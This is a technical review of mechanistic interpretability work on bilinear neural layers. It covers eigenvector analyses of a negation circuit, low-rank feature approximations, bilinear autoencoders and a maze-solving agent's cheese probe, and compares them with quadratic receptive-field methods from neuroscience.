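Two output features in layer 4 are active on negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". Pearce and colleagues name each feature after the phrase it helps to complete. The not-good feature raises the scores of "good", "safe" and "nice", and the not-bad feature raises the scores of "bad", "hurt" and "sad".

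The two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.975, which is within 13 degrees of exactly opposite, so they are essentially the two ends of one axis. An ordinary SAE needs two features to represent both ends because its activations are never negative, a limitation that *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* also points out. Reversing u reverses the sign of every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. So if the encoder directions are as nearly opposite as the decoder directions, one eigendecomposition describes both features almost completely.

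Pearce and colleagues examined the 15 strongest interactions for the not-good feature. Input features that make negative words more likely interact strongly with features for negation words, while both kinds have negligible self-interactions. The layer therefore behaves like an AND gate in which the not-good feature needs both a negative context and a negation. In a sad passage, the word "not" shifts the prediction from words like "sad" to words like "good". The one positive-sentiment feature among the inputs has an interaction of the opposite sign with negation. All 15 interactions are much larger than typical cross-interactions, which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

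Two eigenvalues are outliers, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only their eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature's activation, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active.

In explaining the geometry, Pearce and colleagues first say that the features drawn as blue squares raise negative words, but a paragraph later they call them positive-sentiment features. The first description must be right, because the circuit turns a negative context into a positive prediction and the only positive-sentiment feature in the table has a different symbol.

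They also say they cherry-picked this circuit. It shows that a trained language model can contain a readable circuit of this kind, but not how common such circuits are.

### One product of two directions

The two eigenvalues fit the rule for a single bilinear neuron, which has eigenvalues (w·v ± |w||v|)/2. Adding them gives w·v = −0.04, and subtracting them gives |w||v| = 1.28. The cosine between w and v is therefore −0.04/1.28, or about −0.03, which makes the two directions almost perpendicular. The two-eigenvector part of the matrix is equivalent to

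1.28 (n·x)(s·x)

where n and s have length one. Judging by the features involved, n is a direction for negation and s a direction for negative sentiment.

If q is the positive eigenvector and p the negative one, n is proportional to √0.62 q + √0.66 p and s to √0.62 q − √0.66 p. q points along n + s, and p points along n − s. The table below shows what each eigenvector contributes if we treat n and s as exactly perpendicular.

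| Input | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation alone (n) | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negative sentiment alone (s) | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negation and negative sentiment (n + s) | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negation and positive sentiment (n − s) | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

Either ingredient alone activates both eigenvectors, and their contributions nearly cancel. When both are present, the input lies along the positive eigenvector and the output is large. A negation in a cheerful passage puts the input along the negative eigenvector, which lowers the not-good feature and so favours the not-bad one.

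The same product explains the interaction table. A feature that overlaps with only one of the two directions has no self-interaction, because one factor of the product is zero. The cross-interaction between a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature is large, and it changes sign when a positive-sentiment feature replaces the negative one.

Any pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs can be written as a product of two directions, so the eigenvalues alone don't show that the layer combines two concepts. The evidence for what the directions mean comes from two other vectors that Pearce and colleagues projected onto the eigenvectors. One is the difference between the unembedding directions of "bad" and "good", and the other is the layer's input when the text is only "not". Each lines up with the matching cluster of input features. Neither vector comes from an SAE, so the labels don't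 depend entirely on the SAE's dictionary.

The directions n and s describe this circuit better than the eigenvectors do. A product of two different directions can be factored in only one way, apart from scaling, and here each factor stands for one idea. Each eigenvector mixes the two ideas, because writing a product as a combination of squares requires the sum and difference of its factors. Someone who labelled the eigenvectors separately might reasonably describe one as "not" in sad passages and the other as "not" in cheerful ones, but those labels would hide the simpler rule.

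The product also needn't correspond to a single neuron, because the layer could spread the calculation over many.

Pearce and colleagues support their account of the circuit with correlations and projections but report no intervention on it. One could test it by subtracting the two eigenvectors' contribution from the layer's output whenever a negation appears, then checking whether the model still assigns "good" a higher probability than "bad" in sad passages. It might, because later layers could compensate or other parts of layer 4 could have the same effect.

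### Two eigenvectors for most features

The survey of output features is better evidence that low-rank structure is common. It covers the story model and two models trained on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. One FineWeb model has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million parameters. In each of the three models, Pearce and colleagues took a bilinear layer about two thirds of the way through and replaced each output feature's matrix with a low-rank approximation. They then correlated the approximated activation with the actual one, using only tokens where the feature was active.

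The correlation between a feature's activation and its approximation averaged about 0.65 with a single eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. After the best rescaling, an approximation with a correlation of 0.65 accounts for 42% of the variation in a feature's activation, and one with a correlation of 0.75 accounts for 56%. The approximation was usually better at high activations, and low correlations generally occurred only for features with low activations.

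The survey makes it unlikely that the negation feature is rare in having a useful two-eigenvector approximation, but the other features' circuits may be harder to interpret. Two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs always define a product of two directions, but those directions may not have meanings as clear as negation and sentiment.

### The same layer with different autoencoders

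The result also depends heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of layer 12 in the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and computed two-eigenvector approximations for the SAEs' features. The dictionaries of these SAEs were 16 times as large as the layer's output, compared with 4 times for the SAEs in the story model.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
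|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Reconstruction error barely improved, but the mean correlation more than tripled. The features of the briefly trained SAEs fell into two groups, one with high correlations and one with low correlations. Longer training moved features into the high group. How often a feature was active had little to do with how well two eigenvectors approximated it.

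The bilinear layer was the same in all five cases, and only the output directions changed. How well a low-rank approximation works therefore depends on the output direction u as well as the layer's weights. The average of 0.17 for the shortest training run also gives the survey a baseline, since it shows that the measure isn't high for every set of SAE features.

Pearce and colleagues interpret the change as a hidden transition near convergence. Longer training may move the encoder towards directions that the layer computes from a few products. Alternatively, the features may become more selective, so that their active tokens resemble one another and vary along fewer directions. That could raise the correlation even if the spectra barely changed. Comparing the eigenvalues across the five SAEs would help distinguish these explanations, because eigenvalues don't depend on which tokens are active.

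The mean correlation still rose by 0.07 in the last doubling, so these figures probably haven't settled. Even after the longest run, two eigenvectors gave a lower mean correlation than one did in the survey. The larger dictionary, the choice of layer or the length of training could explain the gap.

"Loss recovered" usually compares the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output with its loss when that output is removed. A value of 1 would mean a perfect replacement. At 0.66, the reconstruction lacks about a third of the layer's benefit. Eigenvectors that approximate every dictionary feature well can still leave that third unexplained.

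### Inactive tokens and unusual inputs

Restricting the correlation to active tokens leaves out about 98.5% of tokens for an average story-model feature. Pearce and colleagues do this because the small values of inactive features are mostly noise, which is a fair reason if the aim is to explain strong activations. But the measure then can't detect false alarms, where the approximation is large and the real feature is inactive.

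A simple AND gate shows how this could happen. Suppose a feature computes (n·x)(s·x), with n and s perpendicular. Its positive eigenvector contributes ½(q·x)², where q = (n + s)/√2. If n·x and s·x both equal t, the feature and the one-eigenvector approximation both equal t². If s·x is 2t and n·x is zero, the approximation is still t², but the feature is zero. In the negation circuit, the approximation would give the same value for a very sad passage without "not" as for a moderately sad one with it. The active-only correlation would include only the passage with "not", where the approximation is correct, because the feature is zero on the other.

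Adding the negative eigenvector fixes this example, because it subtracts t² in the second case. In real features, the dropped eigenvectors may make similar corrections on inactive tokens. For the not-good feature, Pearce and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 over all tokens, compared with 0.76 over active tokens only. The survey figures have no all-token counterpart.

Ranking eigenvectors by the magnitude of their eigenvalues causes a further problem for one-eigenvector approximations. The not-good feature's largest eigenvalue in magnitude is −0.66, so an approximation that kept only this eigenvector could never be positive, although the feature is active only when its value is positive.

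Eigenvalues also don't reflect how often real inputs point along each eigenvector. Truncating by eigenvalue treats all directions as equally likely, as does the similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, which assumes standard normal inputs. They regard this independence from data as an advantage because it lets their measure detect a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger absent from ordinary data. It is a disadvantage for explaining a model's usual behaviour.

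The published numbers allow a rough check on how much this matters for the negation feature. If the input features pointed in random directions, the standard deviation of their cross-interactions would be the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues, divided by 512. A standard deviation of 0.004 then implies that the squared eigenvalues sum to about 4.2. The two outliers contribute 0.82 to that sum, or about a fifth. For standard normal inputs, the correlation between the truncated and full outputs is the square root of that share, about 0.44. Pearce and colleagues measured 0.66 on real text. The estimate is crude because real features aren't random directions, but the gap suggests that the model's inputs vary more along these two eigenvectors than along most others. If so, the approximation is better than the spectrum alone would indicate.

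An eigendecomposition of a single matrix can also take the data into account. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix C, the eigenvectors of C^(1/2)QC^(1/2) show which patterns matter most on those inputs. The result would depend on the data as well as the weights, but using an SAE already introduces that dependence.

The survey also doesn't measure how truncation affects the model's predictions. For the digit classifiers, Pearce and colleagues dropped eigenvectors and counted the resulting errors. The equivalent test for a language model would be to replace every feature's activation with its two-eigenvector approximation and measure the increase in loss. High correlations for individual features don't guarantee a small increase, since errors in thousands of features can add up.

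### Larger models

The 335-million-parameter model is the largest for which Pearce and colleagues report eigenvector results. They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, to make its layers bilinear. These layers use SwiGLU, whose gate computes t × sigmoid(βt) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate becomes t/2 and the layer is bilinear apart from a constant factor. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of FineWeb, then trained for another 280 million.

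The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned on the same text with its gate intact, or about 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped. The experiment used one graphics card, a single schedule, and about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training. This suggests that an existing model can be made bilinear with little further training. But Pearce and colleagues report no eigenvectors from the converted model, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether they are readable at that size. It is also unknown whether the conversion preserves the original model's circuits or replaces them with different ones that make similar predictions.

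Later work on bilinear language models has mostly measured their performance. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* shows eigenvectors for its image classifiers but compares its story models only on loss and perplexity. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tracked changes during training in a language model with two attention layers and no bilinear feed-forward layers.

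*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) tests a tensor transformer, in which attention is built from products as well. Logan Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb and compared how long they took to reach a loss of 3.0. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well. When the attention was replaced too, the model needed about 4% more batches of data. After allowing for differences in parameters and speed, Riggs estimated that the tensor transformer was somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than the standard design. In smaller models the tensor versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention at that size.

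Understanding these models has proved harder than training them. Later in 2026, Riggs reported being unable to interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small and still finding even toy tasks difficult. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, fewer than either FineWeb model in the survey. Riggs's report is compatible with the findings of Pearce and colleagues, because Riggs was trying to reverse-engineer whole tasks, whereas the survey covers approximations of one layer's features, taken one at a time. A set of readable features is still far from an explanation of a model.

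Riggs also proposed working with invented languages whose rules are known in advance. In an early result from *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, the weights clearly show which verbs follow which names. In this language, "sees" follows "alice" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. Four other rules link words at a distance, such as "beach", then "big", then "at". Two of these appear as positive entries in the attention weights. The other two appear as negative entries, which a second set of negative weights turns into a positive effect, so someone who looked only for large positive entries would miss them.

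*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) identifies only three substantive studies that use tensors to interpret language models, including the work of Pearce and colleagues. The other two are PolySAE, which adds products of features to an SAE's decoder, and TensorLens, which represents a whole transformer's computation on a given input as a fourth-order tensor.

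### Quadratic features fitted to activations

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) applies quadratic forms to ordinary language models by putting the bilinear layer in the autoencoder. It replaces each SAE feature with a product of two projections, (l·x)(r·x). The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of x, instead of x itself. For a vector of 1,024 numbers this table has more than a million entries, so Dooms and Gauderis rearranged the reconstruction error to avoid building the table during training.

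These features can describe curved arrangements of concepts as well as straight directions. A weighted sum of several features is another quadratic form, and its eigenvectors show the few dimensions of activation space it depends on. Researchers can then plot activations in those dimensions. The plots are linear projections, so any shape in them is present in the activations.

Dooms and Gauderis applied this to layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with ordinary SwiGLU layers. They inspected about 50 combined features and published the most interesting ones. In one, the first digits of years form an off-centre circle, and in another, uses of the word "new" form a triangle. A third responds to negated verbs. Most of the concepts were mainly linear, but roughly half of the candidates also had some nonlinear structure.

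The larger 2026 study, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, used a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model and compared three kinds of feature. Unrestricted quadratic forms gave the lowest reconstruction error, followed by sparse mixtures of squares and then single squares. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most of the mixtures well. The unrestricted features were consistently high-rank, and the paper concludes that low-rank structure doesn't emerge unless the autoencoder requires it.

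That finding differs from the survey's, in which nothing forced the matrices for SAE features to be low-rank. The survey's matrices also describe how a trained layer computes a feature, while the Qwen matrices describe patterns in existing activations. A bilinear autoencoder might therefore find a group of activations related to negation without showing which weights produced it.

A single square has the same value at both ends of an axis. This is convenient when both ends represent one concept, but it loses the sign, which determines whether the model predicts "good" or "bad" for the not-good and not-bad features.

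In the 2026 study, individual features agreed by 15 to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. The subspaces those features covered agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels, so the shared subspace is a more reliable finding than any individual feature. The study did not test how removing these features from the model changes its predictions, and leaves that to future work.

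## A maze-solving agent and its cheese detector

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) computes the eigenvectors of a network that acts, whereas classifiers and language models only make predictions. The network is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. An agent suits this method because researchers can delete eigenvectors and check whether the mouse still reaches the cheese.

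The maze is one of 16 games in ProcGen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The games generate new levels at random, which makes it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising them. At each step the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions.

Oozeer and colleagues simplified IMPALA, a convolutional network often used for these games, and made a second version, Bimpala, in which bilinear layers replace the ReLU ones. They trained both versions on the easy levels of four games: Maze, Heist (collect keys to reach a gem), Plunder (sink enemy pirate ships) and Dodgeball. Bimpala matched and sometimes beat the ReLU version, generally learning faster and ending with higher rewards, but it predicted future reward less accurately.

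The comparison may overstate the benefit of bilinear layers. A bilinear convolution has two sets of filters where a ReLU convolution has one, so at equal width it has twice as many weights. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks learn these games faster and generalise better, so some of Bimpala's advantage could come from its size. The comparison is still good evidence that removing the ReLUs does no harm here.

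### From an image patch to an interaction matrix

A convolution applies the same small filters at every position of a grid. Each position holds n numbers, called channels, and a filter of width K takes as input all n channels in a K by K patch. Listing these numbers gives a vector x with nK² entries, so a 3 by 3 patch with 16 channels gives 144 entries.

A bilinear convolution has two filters, w and v, for each output channel. The channel's value at a position is (w·x)(v·x), where x is the input patch at that position. This is an ordinary bilinear neuron whose input is a patch instead of the whole image. An output direction u has one weight per output channel, and the filters determine its interaction matrix Q in the same way that the weight vectors of ordinary neurons did.

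Each eigenvector of Q has nK² entries, so one can reshape it into a filter, which Oozeer and colleagues call an eigenfilter. The layer uses the same weights everywhere, so one eigendecomposition covers every position. Each eigenfilter f produces a map of its activation λ(f·x)² across the maze, and computing the eigenfilters and their maps takes only single-matrix algebra.

Bimpala's convolutions lack the output matrix that mixes neurons in the layers of Pearce and colleagues' networks. Each output channel is therefore a single product, with at most two nonzero eigenvalues by the rule for one neuron.

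Oozeer and colleagues found exactly two nonzero eigenvalues for individual channels and many more for a direction associated with cheese, which they took as a sign that individual channels are not an informative basis. But regardless of what they represent, a single channel has two nonzero eigenvalues and a mixture of m channels can have up to m positive and m negative ones. They also report two eigenvalues for "random" channels, which must mean individual channels picked at random, since a random mixture would generally have many. Comparing the cheese direction with random mixtures would show whether its spectrum is unusual.

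### The cheese probe

The cheese direction comes from a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, separately from the network, to predict some property of the input. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed these probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. If a probe predicts the property accurately on new inputs, one can read the property from those activations with a weighted sum.

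Oozeer and colleagues generated 2,000 mazes with cheese at position (8, 14) and 2,000 without cheese, and trained a probe at each layer to tell them apart. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of "cheese" predictions that are correct with the share of cheese mazes the probe detects. Scores were between 99.88% and 100% at the first convolution and at every residual block, where each block adds a bilinear convolution's output to the block's input.

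These scores are less impressive than they look, because cheese at a fixed place changes the same few pixels every time, and a probe on the raw image would probably do nearly as well. Even random layers can help a probe. Alain and Bengio found that an untrained network's features cut the error on MNIST from 8% to 2%. The data also contain no mazes with cheese elsewhere, so the scores can't distinguish a detector for cheese at (8, 14) from one for cheese anywhere.

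Probes on the bilinear convolutions' own outputs, before the addition, did much worse. From the first convolution to the last, they scored 59.28%, 69.07%, 42.75%, 0%, 69.07% and 40.12%. The repeated 69.07% is suspicious because a probe that always answered "cheese" would get exactly this score on a test set of 800 mazes, 422 of them with cheese, which is a plausible random fifth of the data. A probe that never answered "cheese" would score 0%. At least three of the six probes may therefore have failed to learn anything. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

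A residual block outputs z + g(z), where g is the bilinear convolution, so a probe with weights m computes m·z + m·g(z). The eigenfilters explain only the second term. If that term separated the two kinds of maze well, a probe trained on g(z) alone could have used the same weights and scored well. Those probes scored low, so either they trained badly or most of the cheese signal bypasses the layer that Oozeer and colleagues decomposed.

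### Splitting the probe into channel directions

The probe has a weight for every channel at every position, but an output direction needs one weight per channel. Oozeer and colleagues separated the two with a singular value decomposition. Arrange the probe's weights in a matrix M with a row for each channel and a column for each position. Then

M = Σᵢ σᵢ sᵢ pᵢᵀ

where each sᵢ is a pattern across channels, each pᵢ is a map across positions, and σᵢ gives the size of the component. The first component explains 30% of the variance in the weights, and it takes sixteen to explain 90%.

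That is a lot of components for a detector of one object in one place. If the probe used only a single position, M would have one nonzero column and the first component would account for all of M. Some spread is expected because the cheese covers several pixels and each convolution spreads its effect to more positions. But the probe may also be fitting accidental details of the 4,000 mazes.

Oozeer and colleagues then used s₁ as the output direction for the preceding bilinear convolution and compared the leading eigenfilters on pairs of mazes with and without the cheese. The top positive eigenfilter responds to various patterns in the maze, most strongly to the cheese. The top negative eigenfilter suppresses the response to the other patterns and leaves the response to the cheese largely intact. The two act as a cheese detector only in combination.

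This is a nice example of a positive and a negative square working together, but it rests on looking at activation maps, and s₁ accounts for less than a third of the probe. The signs also need care. Reversing both s₁ and p₁ leaves M unchanged but reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, so a "positive" filter raises the probe's cheese score only where p₁ is positive. The paper's formula for combining several components weights them by σᵢ and leaves out the maps pᵢ. With the maps included, the layer's exact contribution to the probe is

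Σᵢ σᵢ Σᵣ pᵢ(r) xᵣᵀQᵢxᵣ

where xᵣ is the patch around position r and Qᵢ is the interaction matrix for sᵢ. A simpler option would be to skip the decomposition and use the probe's channel weights at the cheese's position as u. That gives one matrix, with no ambiguity about the sign.

Oozeer and colleagues report significant difficulty interpreting the filters from their weights alone, and even the inputs that most activated an eigenvector tended to be uninformative.

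### What happens when eigenvectors are missing

For the ablations, Oozeer and colleagues kept only the top few eigenvectors and ran the agent in 20 mazes, with a limit of 200 steps in each.

| Layer | Eigenvectors kept | Result | Guaranteed by algebra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final convolution | None | Solves mazes, in more steps | No |
| Final convolution | Two per channel | Full performance | Yes |
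| All convolutions | None | Fails, reaching the step limit | No |
| All convolutions | One per channel | Solves mazes, with some wrong moves | No |
| All convolutions | Two per channel | Full performance | Yes |
| Final fully connected layer | One per action | Nearly 100% success | No |

(The paper gives both failure and success for one eigenfilter per channel in all convolutions. The failure must belong to zero, because the same sentence describes every convolution as ablated.)

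A channel never has more than two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two eigenfilters per channel removes nothing. The ablated network computes the same function as the original, up to rounding, and would do so for any task, even with random weights. Oozeer and colleagues nevertheless present two per channel as the number the agent needs to recover its performance.

The result with one eigenfilter per channel is much more interesting because the agent could easily have failed. This ablation replaces every product (w·x)(v·x) with a single square, whose sign can't vary with the input. When w and v are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues are equal in size, so the ablation discards half of the sum of squared eigenvalues. With every bilinear convolution ablated this way at once, the agent made some wrong moves but still found the cheese.

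The action ablation is also a real finding, because an action's score combines many neurons of the final bilinear layer, so its interaction matrix can have many nonzero eigenvalues. The matrix has one very large positive eigenvalue and many other sizeable ones. Keeping only the top eigenvector for each action reduces the layer to one square per action, and the agent still solved nearly every maze.

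Success is a lenient measure, however. On easy mazes, Cobbe and colleagues' agents average about 5 points out of 10 without seeing the maze, so they reach the cheese about half the time. Such an agent would almost never solve 20 mazes out of 20, so the ablated agent clearly still uses what it sees. But a perfect score on 20 mazes is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%. Removing the whole final convolution also left the agent able to solve mazes, and the effect appeared only in the number of steps it took, so the step count would be a better test of the action ablation too.

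### Whether the agent uses the cheese direction

Oozeer and colleagues say their results show that the probes are causally relevant, which is right in a limited sense. The eigenfilters come from the weights, so changing one changes the layer's contribution to the probe by a calculable amount. This explains what produces the probe's reading, but whether the agent uses the same direction to choose its moves depends on the later layers. The ablations didn't test this, because they removed eigenvectors for individual channels and for actions, not for the cheese direction.

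The distinction matters because a probe can be accurate and still find a direction the network doesn't use. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) give an example from the language model Llama-2-7B. They fitted a probe for people's birth years, then swapped two people's activations along the probe's direction to see whether the predicted decade changed to match. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less well, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1.

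Along each principal direction of the activations, the least-squares weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, even a tiny accidental covariance produces a huge weight. The penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the denominator. A cheese probe with weights spread over sixteen components could have the same problem, and this wouldn't show in its near-perfect score.

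Researchers have run direct tests on agents without bilinear layers. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a larger agent in the same maze game and found 11 of 128 channels at one layer that track the cheese. Replacing these channels' activations with those from another maze changed the agent's preferred action at a key junction in 40% of cases when that maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself was more effective, so the agent must also track it in other ways.

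Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested probe directions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using probes that predict where an agent will move in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations made the agent take the longer of two routes in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. Probes trained on the raw observation were far worse at predicting the agent's moves, so its layers had evidently computed something that a linear probe couldn't get from the board.

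A similar experiment on Bimpala would subtract the cheese direction from a residual block's output, or add it at an empty square, and record where the mouse goes. Deleting the eigenfilters that contribute to the direction would be a weaker test, because the cheese signal may still reach later layers through the block's direct connection. If the mouse's route did change with the edits, the eigenfilters would provide an exact formula for how one layer's weights contribute to the cheese direction, which Mini and Bush's teams don't have.

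## The same method in neuroscience and in ordinary networks

Neuroscientists used eigenvectors of quadratic forms to describe cells in the visual system decades before anyone did the same for a bilinear layer. They analyzed one output at a time, without a third-order tensor. Their results look a lot like the digit eigenvectors, and they ran into many of the same problems of interpretation.

### Quadratic forms as receptive fields

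A neuron's receptive field describes which inputs make it respond. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, worked out how to analyse a receptive field that is a quadratic function of the image:

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

Here H is a symmetric matrix, f holds the linear weights and c is a constant, so H/2 corresponds to the interaction matrix Q. Using the eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues μᵢ of H, they rewrite g(x) as Σ ½μᵢ(vᵢ·x)² + fᵀx + c. The first term is the sum of the eigenvector activations.

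Their examples come from a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. They moved a 16 by 16 pixel window over natural images and learned quadratic functions whose outputs changed as slowly as possible. Many of these functions behaved like complex cells, V1 neurons that respond to stripes at a particular angle regardless of their exact position. In one such function, the top two eigenvectors are patches of stripes at the same angle, shifted a quarter of a cycle from each other, with eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54. The eigenvectors with the two most negative eigenvalues, −5.00 and −4.96, are stripes at right angles to those.

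With a linear term present, the top eigenvector is generally not the input that maximises the output. Berkes and Wiskott look instead for the best input of a fixed length r, usually the average length of real inputs. Setting the derivative to zero under that constraint gives

x = (λI − H)⁻¹f

where λ lies between μ₁, the largest eigenvalue, and μ₁ + |f|/r. The length of x falls as λ rises, so one can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the interval. For very small r the best input points along f, and for very large r it points along the top eigenvector.

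This matters for bilinear layers with biases, where the usual method is to append a constant 1 to the input and decompose the enlarged matrix. If (v, β) is that matrix's top eigenvector and β is not zero, dividing by β makes the last entry 1, and v/β is the best input of length |v|/|β|. But that length depends only on the weights and may be very different from the length of a real image. Berkes and Wiskott's calculation gives the best input for any chosen length.

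They then look for the changes to the best input that lower the output least, and call these directions invariances. Without a linear term, the invariances are the remaining eigenvectors in order, because the second derivative of the output along the path from v₁ to vᵢ is μᵢ − μ₁. In the striped unit, moving all the way from the first pattern to its shifted copy keeps 99.6% of the output. Moving towards stripes at a different angle lowers the output below 80% after 55 degrees of the 90-degree path.

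Some directions can look invariant by chance, so Berkes and Wiskott compared the second derivatives with 50,000 from random quadratic forms, scaled to have the same output mean and variance on the same images. They found that 28% of the invariances were significant by this test. A similar test would help decide how many of a digit's eigenvectors, ranked by eigenvalue, are worth interpreting.

### Three warnings from 2006

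Berkes and Wiskott argue that only the eigenvectors with the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues should be read as pictures of what a unit responds to. They treat the others as changes to apply to the best input. One of their eigenvectors looks shapeless alone, but applying it to the best input bends that input's stripes. They criticise two earlier studies for discarding eigenvectors as "unstructured". On this reading, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 5, which shows the top stroke in a slightly different position, may describe a shift of the first pattern that the unit tolerates, rather than a second stroke detector.

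They also warn that the squares are not unique. Scale each positive eigenvector by the square root of half its eigenvalue, and any rotation of the scaled set gives new patterns whose squares add up to the same output. When they rotated the striped unit's eigenvectors at random, the stripes became much harder to see. The negative eigenvectors have the same freedom. The two groups can even mix, since for any number t

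a² − b² = (a cosh t + b sinh t)² − (a sinh t + b cosh t)²

If the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors are the only one of these sets in which every pattern is perpendicular to the others. That makes them convenient, but there is no reason to expect a network's output to be built from perpendicular parts.

The third warning is that the best input may be unlike anything the system normally receives. One sign of this is an output far outside the usual range, which would be easy to check in the digit classifiers.

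### Estimating the matrix from spikes

Berkes and Wiskott knew the coefficients of their functions, but experimenters can't read the weights of a living neuron, so they estimate a matrix from its responses with a method called spike-triggered covariance. They show the neuron random stimuli, collect the ones that came just before a spike, and compare the spread of those stimuli with the spread of the full set. In *Features and dimensions* (2005), Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck trace the idea to work by Bryant and Segundo on neurons' responses to injected currents.

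A short calculation connects this to the interaction matrix. Suppose the stimuli are standard normal and the neuron fires at the rate c + xᵀQx, ignoring the fact that a rate can't be negative. The average of xxᵀ over all stimuli is the identity matrix I. Over the stimuli that precede spikes, it is

I + 2Q/(c + tr Q)

This matrix has the same eigenvectors as Q. Directions with positive eigenvalues in Q, which neuroscientists call excitatory filters, have more variance than usual before a spike. Directions with negative eigenvalues, called suppressive filters, have less.

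In *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (2005), Rust, Schwartz and colleagues applied the method to 59 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaque monkeys. For each neuron, they displayed random black and white bars at the angle that neuron responded to most strongly, changing the pattern every 10 milliseconds for 15 to 80 minutes. They represented each spike by the 16 patterns before it, as a list of up to 512 numbers. The average of these lists captures any linear response. They removed each list's component along that average, computed the covariance matrix of what was left, and took its eigenvectors.

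With a limited number of spikes, some eigenvalues will be unusually large or small by chance. To measure this effect, they shifted the spike train by a random amount of time, which breaks its connection with the stimulus but keeps the timing between spikes. Repeating this 500 times gave a 99% range for the largest and smallest eigenvalues expected by chance. If any eigenvalue from the unshifted data fell outside the range, they accepted the most extreme one and ran the test again on the remaining directions, until none fell outside.

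The standard models have one filter for a simple cell, a V1 neuron that responds only to stripes in the right position, and two for a complex cell. Rust and colleagues found one to three additional excitatory filters in every simple cell, and suppressive filters in 41 of the 59 neurons. One complex cell had seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters. All the excitatory ones matched movement in one direction, and most of the suppressive ones matched movement in the opposite direction. In neurons with suppressive filters, suppression could reduce the strongest response by 63% on average.

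They also tested some of the filters by playing them back to the neurons as short films. One cell responded strongly to its sixth excitatory filter, although the standard model predicted only a weak response. Adding a suppressive filter to an excitatory one reduced the response. Like the adversarial masks for the digit classifiers, these films test whether a pattern taken from a matrix changes the output.

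### Suppressive filters and negative digit eigenvectors

The neurons' filters closely resemble the digit classifiers' eigenvectors. Excitatory filters often come in pairs that show one pattern in two positions, as the top eigenvectors for the digit 5 do. Suppressive filters often match the main alternative to the preferred stimulus, such as movement in the opposite direction for a neuron that detects movement, or the stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9 for the digit 4.

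The negative parts work differently, though. In a bilinear layer, an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue subtracts from the score, whereas suppression in most of the neurons mainly divided the response, which no quadratic form can do. Spike-triggered covariance can handle this because, as *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) explains, it uses the matrix only to find the directions that matter. A separate measurement then determines how the filters' outputs combine. The eigenvalues in this method therefore rank directions by their change in variance, and need not be the weights of squared terms.

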